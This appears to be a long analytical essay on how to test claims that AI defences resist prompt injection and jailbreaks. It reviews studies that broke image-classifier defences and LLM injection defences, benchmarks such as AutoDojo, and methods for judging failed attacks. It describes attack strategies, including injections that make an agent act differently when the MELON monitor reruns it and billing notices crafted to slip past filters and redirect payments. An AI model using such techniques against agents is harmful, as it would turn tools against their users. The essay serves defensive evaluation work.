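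An attack's chance of success is rarely the same on every attempt, so it helps to report results for several budgets. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat reports that, when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. With the additional safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

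Finding an attack can take weeks, but repeating it may take almost no effort, so a claim about how hard a system is to break has to specify whether it covers the first break or later ones. Even an accurate claim also needs a date, because the first break can become easier without any change to the defence. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 70% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, but only 31% when Argon was, with the same limit of 150 queries. A developer who had tested the model against the weaker attacker and claimed that it was hard to break might have been right only until Argon became available.

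For a product, the cost of an attack still seems the better measure, because every buyer already accepts some risk and needs to know how much protection the product adds. Nasr and colleagues' approach suits a paper that calls a defence robust without mentioning a budget. Such a paper claims that the defence works, not that it is expensive to defeat, so any attack within its threat model is a fair test.

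### What developers said in 2026

Developers' public statements vary greatly in how much they specify about the attacker. In a safety overview, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, even over longer interactions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model and attributes "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" to Fable, the version open to everyone. Google wrote on a page about its Workspace office software that it is "continuously improving" its language models' resistance to indirect prompt injection. The table compares these statements with the result Kurakin and colleagues reported for Gemini 4 Argon.

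| Statement | Attacker | Attack budget | Successful attack | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "significantly more robust" | Users attempting jailbreaks | Not stated | Not defined | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic: "strong" safeguards | People seeking to misuse the model | Not stated | Not defined | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google: "continuously improving" resistance | Anyone who plants hidden instructions | Not stated | Not defined | Not stated |
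| Kurakin and colleagues: 66% of scenarios resisted | A swarm of 16 Gemini 4 Argon agents that cannot see the defender's reasoning | 320 queries per scenario | The exact tool call the attacker wanted | Gemini 4 Argon, without outside defences |

OpenAI's statement is comparative, so equally skilled teams could refute it by spending the same effort on both models and breaking Astra at least as often. A small difference in Astra's favour would be harder to interpret, since OpenAI doesn't say how large a difference is "significant". On OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Anyone with the same tests could check those numbers, but a high refusal rate on a fixed set would not show how Astra fares against people who study the model and write new requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate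 sections for "static" and "multiturn" jailbreak evaluations, so readers can at least tell that some of the tests are static.

In August 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 and named the attacker as GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In OpenAI's tests, attacks hidden in material that an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The article notes that these figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

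Naming an attacker helps outsiders only if they can use that attacker. Kurakin and colleagues couldn't reproduce most adaptive attackers, because developers withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The one public tool they could run broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of 80 scenarios, while a version of their own attacker, using 25 queries per scenario, broke it in 6. A customer who relied on the public tool would have seen a third as many failures.

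No test result could refute the word "strong" in Anthropic's statement. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of two earlier Anthropic models, shows how a number would have made the statement testable. The researchers used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful goals, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each apparent success was real. The most effective search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the goals. That result would have refuted a claim that such a search succeeds on fewer than 5%, but it can't settle whether the model's safeguards are strong.

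Anthropic has also made narrower claims. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls. Testers could refute this claim by trying the technique many times and succeeding clearly more than 1% of the time. If they changed the technique first, people might dispute whether it was still the same one, so the claim needs a definition of what counts as a variant.

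The Decoder reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. One success in a rerun with the same attacks would contradict that result as a statement about how the model behaves in those scenarios. A success with a new attack would contradict only the broader claim that websites can't hijack the browser agent, which readers may infer from Anthropic's figure. The article also reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. That budget is much smaller than the 200 attempts in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6.

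A robustness claim that gives only the model's name, such as "Opus 4.8 resists prompt injection", can leave readers unsure which configuration it covers. According to VentureBeat, injections against the browser agent based on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning turned off, none succeeded. VentureBeat also reports that the only prompt injection results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 were for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Carlini and colleagues write that withstanding attackers who ignore a defence is a bare minimum, and in no way suggests that the defence will withstand attackers who take it into account.

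Google would break its promise of continuous improvement if resistance stopped improving, but it doesn't say which version to use as a baseline or which test to repeat. If one release did worse than the last, Google could reply that it meant the trend over several years.

The figure for Gemini 4 Argon is easier to challenge. Another team could rebuild the scenarios from the published description, run a similar swarm, and check whether the model resists attack in about two thirds of them. If a better attacker broke the model in half the scenarios with 320 queries, the original measurement would still be valid, but nobody could then claim that the model resists every attacker with that budget 66% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues don't claim this. They were trying to show that prompt injection remains unsolved. They had also switched off the defences that Google places around the model, so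 a customer of the finished product would need a separate test.

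## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Researchers have often attacked published defences again, using the designers' own threat models. Most of the original robustness claims turned out to be false. The early cases concern image classifiers, and the later ones language models.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

By 2017, attempts to build classifiers that labelled adversarial images correctly had gone badly, so several teams tried to detect such images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered three attackers. The first didn't know a detector was present, the second knew everything about it, including its parameters, and the third knew how it was trained but had no access to the finished detector.

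Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. One detector caught 99% of the images made with two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

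Another detector did much better at first, catching 98.5% of the handwritten digits that the stronger attack had altered. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack against the protected network instead of the unprotected one. It succeeded on every image, with changes only about 10% larger than an unprotected network required. Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped, because an attacker who trained a copy on different images and attacked the copy could fool the original 98% of the time.

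Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to be robust against an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. The usual attack on a classifier follows the gradient in many small steps. Such defences leave the attack with no usable gradient, for example by rounding the image so that a tiny change has no effect, or by altering it at random before each classification. The attack then fails, although images that would fool the network still exist, as close to the original as before.

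One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the defence in place when computing the network's answer but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. For defences that relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of one such defence had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and the attack using averaged gradients reduced it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely, and their attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time.

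The claims for the two remaining defences, which both trained the classifier on adversarial images, held up. One of them generated new adversarial images throughout training and still had 47% accuracy under attack. The other was published with a claim of only 16% accuracy, already measured under a strong attack, so there was little left to refute.

Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from recent conferences, almost all of which had already faced attacks that their designers called adaptive, and got past every one. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, and a detector reported to catch 71.4% of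 adversarial images caught none.

Many of the earlier attacks were called adaptive but were barely tailored to the defences they tested. Designers often reused an attack that had broken some previous defence without changing it. Others stopped their attacks too soon, after 20 to 40 steps in one case. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but they had to work out a different attack for each defence, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. They sent their results to the designers, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

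The underlying weakness remains. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images with publicly available models and with techniques known for over a decade, then showed them to commercial systems whose internals they couldn't see. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or miss prohibited content, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

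### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers moved on to language models, many went back to weaker tests. Nasr and colleagues judged in October 2025 that researchers were testing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection less well than they had tested image defences a decade earlier. Most designers used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence.

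Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording or markers to what the model reads.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate program to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

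Nasr and colleagues also used four kinds of attacker, all of which try attacks, check how well they work and revise the promising ones. A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internals to choose changes in wording. They found this unreliable for text and used it against only one defence. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained with rewards for better attacks. A search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite the best ones, here for up to 800 queries. The fourth kind was people they recruited through a public contest.

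For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring program. They followed the original tests where they could. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard set of agent tasks, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attack reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, which is about the same as with no defence.

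The most informative comparison covers the seven defences that work with any model. The table shows the ASR of the stock attack that comes with the agent tasks and of the search attacker, on two models from 2025.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
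| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, most of the defences made little difference to the search attacker. PIGuard did best, but it also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

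The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. Spotlighting cut the ASR from 75% to 47%, so it had some effect on this model even against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised the ASR for GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their main result, an ASR of over 90% for most defences, comes from choosing a strong attack for each defence, and it doesn't hold for every model the defence might protect.

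### What knowing about MELON was worth

MELON runs the agent twice, first as normal and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from that material and not from the user's request, so MELON flags an injection.

Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON with a search program that had no information about how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the program reached an attack success rate of 76%, because some of its injections happened to take effect only in the real run. They then gave the program MELON's published design and code. It soon produced injections that told the agent to behave differently in the two runs, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

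The extra 19 points measure how much keeping the design secret protected MELON against this attacker. Whether they matter depends on the claim being tested. If MELON had claimed that attackers who don't know the design achieve fewer than 10% of their goals, the first result would refute it and the second would be unnecessary. If it had claimed that attackers fail at least a fifth of the time, the first result would be consistent with the claim and the second would refute it. The design is published, so there is little reason to assume that attackers don't know it.

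### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. Entrants wrote text that an agent would come across while it worked, and they could watch its reasoning and actions as it ran. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

Nasr and colleagues compared the entrants with the search program in 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the entrants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A developer who had run only the program would have recorded about nine scenarios as withstanding attack, even though human entrants broke them.

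Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program, so the result doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker. The entrants did better as a group partly because there were many of them, each starting afresh with different ideas, while the program had a single run at each scenario. Most submissions failed, too. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model in the contest, which was enough because so many people tried.

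### AutoDojo

Contests are expensive, and nobody can repeat one exactly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) objected in *AutoDojo* that Nasr and colleagues' attacks often had a human in the loop, which makes them hard to reproduce. AutoDojo is an automated test that other researchers can run. It assumes a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only whether each injection works. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews the earlier attempts, guesses the type of defence and writes a new injection. As in Google's threat model, the same injection has to work across different user requests.

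Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Four of the ten are system-level defences, which limit what an agent can do even if an attacker has manipulated the model. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, an older and easily misled model. The last column is the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Kind | ASR, stock attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Tasks completed |
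|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filtering | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
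| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Three of the six filters, Reminder, Spotlighting and PromptGuard, were already weak against the stock attack. The other three had looked effective but lost much of their apparent protection when attacked again. Progent, CaMeL and ROPE remained effective. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but stayed low. DRIFT works partly like a filter, because it uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

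Some of AutoDojo's figures are lower than those for the stock attack because Ma and colleagues required the program to return a new injection, even if an old one had worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked best, so the higher figure is a better guide to the risk.

The attack succeeded more often when the user left more decisions to the agent. With PIGuard in place, the ASR was 17.3% when the user specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list. The second figure is based on only 24 cases, and one of the other task sets Ma and colleagues tried did not show this pattern. Still, the result fits OpenAI's advice to avoid giving its browser agent broad instructions.

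Ma and colleagues also gave the attacking program more information, including PIGuard's own scores for each injection. Its ASR against PIGuard fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The program had begun writing injections that got past the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. Giving an attacker more information can't make a defence stronger, because the attacker can ignore it. The lower figure therefore reflects a limitation of the program, and a tester who had run only that version would have overestimated PIGuard's robustness.

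Several people who worked on AutoDojo also helped to design PIGuard, DRIFT or ROPE. AutoDojo reports PIGuard's failure plainly, but a test of ROPE by people with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

### Why the original tests misled

A detector can score well by learning the wording of particular attacks. AutoDojo's stock attack against PIGuard was a message, hidden in a bill, that openly addressed the AI and told it what to do first. PIGuard removed nearly all of it. AutoDojo's rewritten attack had the same goal but read like an ordinary billing notice with new payment details. Nothing in it looked like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker. The original result was accurate for text that looks like a typical injection, but PIGuard's users need protection from any text that makes the agent do something harmful.

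The detector whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues reduced from 71.4% to zero had a similar flaw. It added random noise to an image and checked how much the network's scores changed, on the assumption that adversarial images are unusually fragile. Existing attack programs did produce odd images, some very fragile and others that made the network suspiciously confident. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose scores imitated those of a normal picture of something else, so the detector did not flag them.

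A defence can also appear to work because of the data it was tested on. One detector that Carlini and Wagner examined relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images of handwritten digits. They traced the difference to the edges of the images, which are almost always blank in normal images but where the attack had left faint marks. They found no such difference in small colour photographs, which have no blank border.

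A low ASR may also have nothing to do with the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Ma and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.3% without a defence. Anybody who added a filter to either model, even one that did nothing, could report an ASR of about zero if they ran only the stock attack. Testers can catch this mistake by first running the attack without the defence, because an attack that already fails can't show what the defence contributes.

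Defences that obfuscated gradients seemed robust because the attacker's search failed, and there were often warning signs. A classifier that combined thermometer encoding with training on adversarial images kept 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network. An attacker with full access to the classifier should never do worse than one without it, so the designers should have realised that their white-box attack was broken. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy to 30%, lower than training on adversarial images achieved by itself.

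Even experts who study a defence can pick the wrong attack at first. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector that relied on randomness, it still caught 60% of their images. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack by an informed adversary. Instead they worked out why the attack was failing and changed its objective.

### Can a failure rate be inferred?

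Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated a total of 44 defences and defeated 42 of them at least in part. The 44 aren't a random sample, so this 95% rate isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that the next published defence will fail.

Each team chose its defences differently. Carlini and Wagner took the first papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their conditions. Neither choice depended on which defences looked weak. But Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs, which were perhaps the most likely to hold. Tramèr and colleagues looked for variety, and if they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they initially selected, whatever the result.

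The most important omission is in Nasr and colleagues' study. They skipped defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted material, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they used. They explain this openly and add that such defences suit only some tasks. So "twelve out of twelve" applies only to defences that try to make a model recognise or ignore malicious text.

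The attackers weren't independent either. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four studies, so the count partly reflects the skill of a small, unusually capable group. Other attackers might have failed more often. Some failed attacks may also have gone unpublished, since failing to break a defence makes a less interesting paper.

"Defeated" also covers very different results, from a classifier whose accuracy fell to zero to one that was fooled 45% of the time. One of the nine methods Athalye and colleagues counted was designed for studying adversarial images, not as a defence. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests were inadequate, and they say the ideas behind the defences may still have some merit. A defence may still be worth using even if a small fall in accuracy refutes the claim made for it.

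A low attack success rate against a static attack set is weak evidence of how well a defence will hold up against attackers who adapt. On GPT-4o mini, the stock attack had a 0.0% success rate against both PIGuard and CaMeL. Under AutoDojo, the rate rose to 28.0% for PIGuard and stayed at zero for CaMeL.

Other teams have found the same gap. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight prompt injection defences tested, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% against each. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest static attack on each defence had an ASR of 21.7% on one small model, averaged across defences, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. The gap was about half as large on a second model.

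So if the email assistant's maker adds a filter and reports an ASR of zero on a public list of injections, a customer should expect the figure to rise once someone seriously tries to break the filter, though nobody can say by how much. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using up to 800 queries and the filter's own confidence scores. AutoDojo reached 4.6% on the related Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different tasks and only six rounds. Neither figure is PIGuard's true failure rate, and the stronger automated attackers that Kurakin and colleagues built in 2026 might exceed both.

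### Defences that held

Some defences have survived re-evaluation. They include the two image defences whose claims held up in 2018, the system-level defences in AutoDojo, and a simpler defence in a 2026 paper. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from the models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The task was narrow, since a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

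A defence can also block attacks by preventing the agent from doing its job. For example, a defence that stops an email assistant from sending anything also stops it from forwarding a contract to an attacker. GPT-4o mini completed 26.3% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without it. Progent reduced the agent's task completion only slightly on the tasks in the table above, but on a second, more open-ended set, both models that Ma and colleagues tested with it completed fewer than 7% of their tasks.

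System-level defences have also been tested less severely than the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers of these defences, like those of earlier ones, have reported most of their results on static attack sets. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent. Progent cut the ASR of the static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. But they used one hand-written attack template against one small model, and they say the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but does not establish it. AutoDojo's six rounds were a somewhat harder test. Neither test came close to 800 queries per scenario, or to a contest with 500 people.

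## What a failed attack is evidence of

In October 2026, the team that designed *RAISED*, a defence against prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack that failed on most of the models and defences they tested, but they wrote that a failed run of the attack is "not evidence of adaptive robustness". *RAISED* trains an agent to respond to a document containing hidden instructions as it would have responded to the clean document. It had done well against static attacks, cutting the attack success rate (ASR) on one set of tasks from 39.5% to 1.0% for the open-weight model Gemma-4-12B.

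Their reason was the way the attack learns. PISmith, the published program they used, trains a language model to write injections for a particular target. It rewards injections that work, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones. When every injection fails, they all receive zero reward, even those that nearly worked, and the model finishes training about as skilled as it started. The researchers had therefore learned only that PISmith's early guesses didn't work.

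An attack can fail for reasons other than a strong defence. The attacking program may have a bug, or it may have stopped too soon. The goal may be impossible, for example if an email assistant has no way to forward attachments. Testers have to rule out such explanations before crediting the defence.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A failed attack always agrees with the claim that a system resists attack. Whether it would very probably have succeeded if that claim were false depends on the attack.

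Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) calls uninformative results of this kind "bad evidence, no test". One of its examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which promised cancer patients a treatment chosen by a prediction model. The model's developers were supposed to check its predictions against data they had held back. But they had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best, so the check had little chance of exposing a bad model. When researchers elsewhere kept the two sets of data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. A developer does much the same thing by dropping the injections that succeeded, without disclosing it, and reporting a low ASR on the rest.

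A sincere attempt to refute a claim is a severe test only if the method is capable of finding the flaw. Mayo makes this point in reply to readers who take Popper to mean that sincere attempts at refutation are enough to support a claim. The researchers who tested RAISED were sincere, but their attacker never had anything to learn from.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is sound when the attack is more capable. Suppose the email assistant has either one particular weakness or none, and let s be the probability that the testers' search would find the weakness if it were there. A sound assistant is certain to survive the search, while a weak one survives with probability 1 − s, so survival is 1/(1 − s) times as probable for a sound assistant as for a weak one. If the probability that the assistant is sound was 50% before the search, survival raises it to 51% when s is 0.05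 (a ratio of about 1.05) and to 91% when s is 0.9 (a ratio of 10).

This calculation is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to the claim and updates it, whereas Mayo's severity measures how well a test has probed the claim. A claim can be probable and still be poorly tested. In this simple case both approaches make the result depend on s, but they can disagree when somebody chooses the claim after seeing the data. Suppose a developer tests an assistant with many kinds of injections, notices that the few in calendar invitations happened to fail, and announces that the assistant resists injections in calendar invitations. Many Bayesians accept that the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under the rival hypotheses, so it doesn't matter whether anyone thought of the hypothesis beforehand. Mayo objects that someone free to pick a hypothesis afterwards will very often find one that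 fits, even if it is false. Mayo's approach seems safer for robustness claims, since the developer usually chooses both the claim and the test, and readers rarely hear about the claims that didn't work out.

Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with a weak rival. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, which makes the hypothesis that 90% are white look very good by comparison, but it hardly rules out that 30% or 60% are white. Similarly, one failed injection refutes the claim that every injection works on the email assistant, but it gives almost no support to the claim that fewer than 1% do.

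*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises a serious objection to Mayo's account by pointing out that it includes no general way to calculate how probable a result would be if the claim were false. This is a problem with AI systems because a claim about them can be false in many ways. An assistant might have a weakness that anyone would find in a minute, or one that would take a specialist a year to find, and s is quite different in the two cases.

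In practice, a claim based on a failed attack should specify which weakness it concerns. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) describes a principle of Mayo's for statistical tests, under which a result is evidence that an effect of a given size is absent only if the test would probably have given a different result had the effect been there. By the same principle, a failed search for attacks is evidence against the kinds of weakness it would probably have found, but has little bearing on other kinds.

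### Checking that the attack works

The simplest check is to run the same attack without the defence, as with the stock attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini. RAISED was tested on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two standard collections of agent tasks with injections. On Gemma, the basic InjecAgent attacks also rarely worked without a defence, succeeding 1.0% of the time, so the 0.0% measured with RAISED is almost no evidence of RAISED's effect. The fall from 39.5% to 1.0% on AgentDojo is far more informative.

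Carlini and colleagues recommend a more careful version of this check, in which testers remove only the parts meant to provide security. If the attack still fails, something incidental is blocking it. The email assistant, for instance, might read only the first 500 words of each message to save money. An injection at the end of a long email would then fail with or without the filter, until the maker raised the limit.

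Another check is to loosen the limits on the attacker until the attack succeeds. For images, Carlini and colleagues expect any attack to reach 100% success when the changes are unlimited, if only because the attacker can replace the image with one of something else. An attack that falls short of this has a fault. Text has no equivalent limit to remove, but testers can give the attacker extra powers, such as the ability to put a request in the user's own message. If the assistant won't forward a contract when its user asks it to, an injection test with that goal can't show that it resists injections. The RAISED researchers guarded against part of this problem by making sure that the agent always had the tool the attacker wanted it to use.

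Testers should also lengthen the search. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether more attacks succeed. If more do, the original search was too short, and the longer one may be too short as well.

No single attack is best against every model, so testers need several that work in different ways. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little, and they recommend counting a case as broken if any attack broke it. If one attack succeeds in 10 cases out of 100 and a second succeeds in a different 10, the system has failed in 20, although each attack has a success rate of 10%.

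Even a well-known attack can fail because of how a particular software library implements it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on image classifiers, scoring each by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved across all sizes of change to the image. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such differences often come from small details, such as how many times the attack restarts. A developer who happened to use the second library would have found the same classifier much more robust. Because the score compares the attacks only with each other, even 100% would not rule out a stronger attack.

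Finally, testers should check that the agent can still complete its tasks when nobody is attacking it. When the RAISED researchers trained Gemma more conventionally, on fixed example answers, the attack success rate on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 53.4% to 1.5%. But the share of those tasks that the agent completed without an attack also fell, from 61.7% to 17.5%. Some of the attacks may therefore have failed for reasons that had little to do with the agent recognising an injection.

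Carlini and colleagues say that their checks are neither necessary nor sufficient. They think some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every check, and they note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 failed at least one.

### Planting a weakness

Running an attack on a system with a known weakness gives a rough idea of s. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking any new attack this way, by building a deliberately insecure model and confirming that the attack breaks it. The customer testing the email assistant could have somebody outside the test team prepare ten copies of it, each altered to have a different weakness. One might obey instructions in calendar invitations, and another might obey instructions only in very long threads. If the team found seven of the ten weaknesses in the time allowed, s would be around 0.7 for weaknesses like these. Most tests provide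 no estimate of s, so this one would be useful even though ten copies is a small sample and real weaknesses may be harder to find than invented ones.

Jung and Szyller used an ordinary image classifier to find training images that a small change seemed likely to move into another category. They gave each of these images, which they called canaries, the wrong label that the classifier rated most likely, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled "dog". They then trained a new classifier on the canaries and the rest of the data, with a defence in place. Where the new classifier had learned a wrong label, they searched for a small change to the image that would make the classifier output the true one.

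One of the defences was training on adversarial images. When 1% of the training images were turned into canaries, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Using changes of the same maximum size, the search restored the true label for 91.10% of the canaries whose wrong label the classifier had learned.

This result does not imply a hidden failure rate of 91%, because an ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a successful attack on a canary turns a wrong answer into the right one. The classifier had learned each wrong label despite many similar images with correct labels, so it isn't surprising that a small change to the image could undo it. Jung and Szyller also chose images whose classifications were likely to be easy to change.

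That choice explains only part of the gap. With a related defence called TRADES, they tried picking the images and wrong labels at random. The search still recovered the true label for 52.27% of the canaries that the classifier had learned, compared with an ordinary success rate of 38.78%. Their usual method of choosing canaries gave 64.29%. So mislabelled images seem easier to attack even when they are picked at random, although the classifier learned fewer than a fifth of the random wrong labels, and those it learned may not be typical.

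The audit does show that the result of an attack depends heavily on where testers aim it. It also found that three defences with similar ordinary success rates, between 35% and 39%, had rates on canaries that ranged from 64% to 91%. I would be cautious about ranking the defences by their canary rates, since each rate covers only the wrong labels that the classifier had learned, and the share learned ranged from 67% to 98%.

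Jung and Szyller also used canaries to search for counterexamples to two certified defences, and found none. Against one of them, randomised smoothing, the search recovered the true label for 26.92% of the learned canaries when it could make larger changes, so the search itself was working. But the average certified radius was 0.061 for canaries, compared with 0.449 for normal images. That left very little room to find a counterexample, so the search's failure within that radius is only weak evidence that the certificates are sound.

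Only someone who controls the training can run this audit, so the email assistant's customer couldn't. A developer could, but would be auditing a specially trained copy rather than the model on sale.

### Stronger attackers

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weaker than the one a real attacker will use. The best evidence of this comes from prompt injection tests in 2026.

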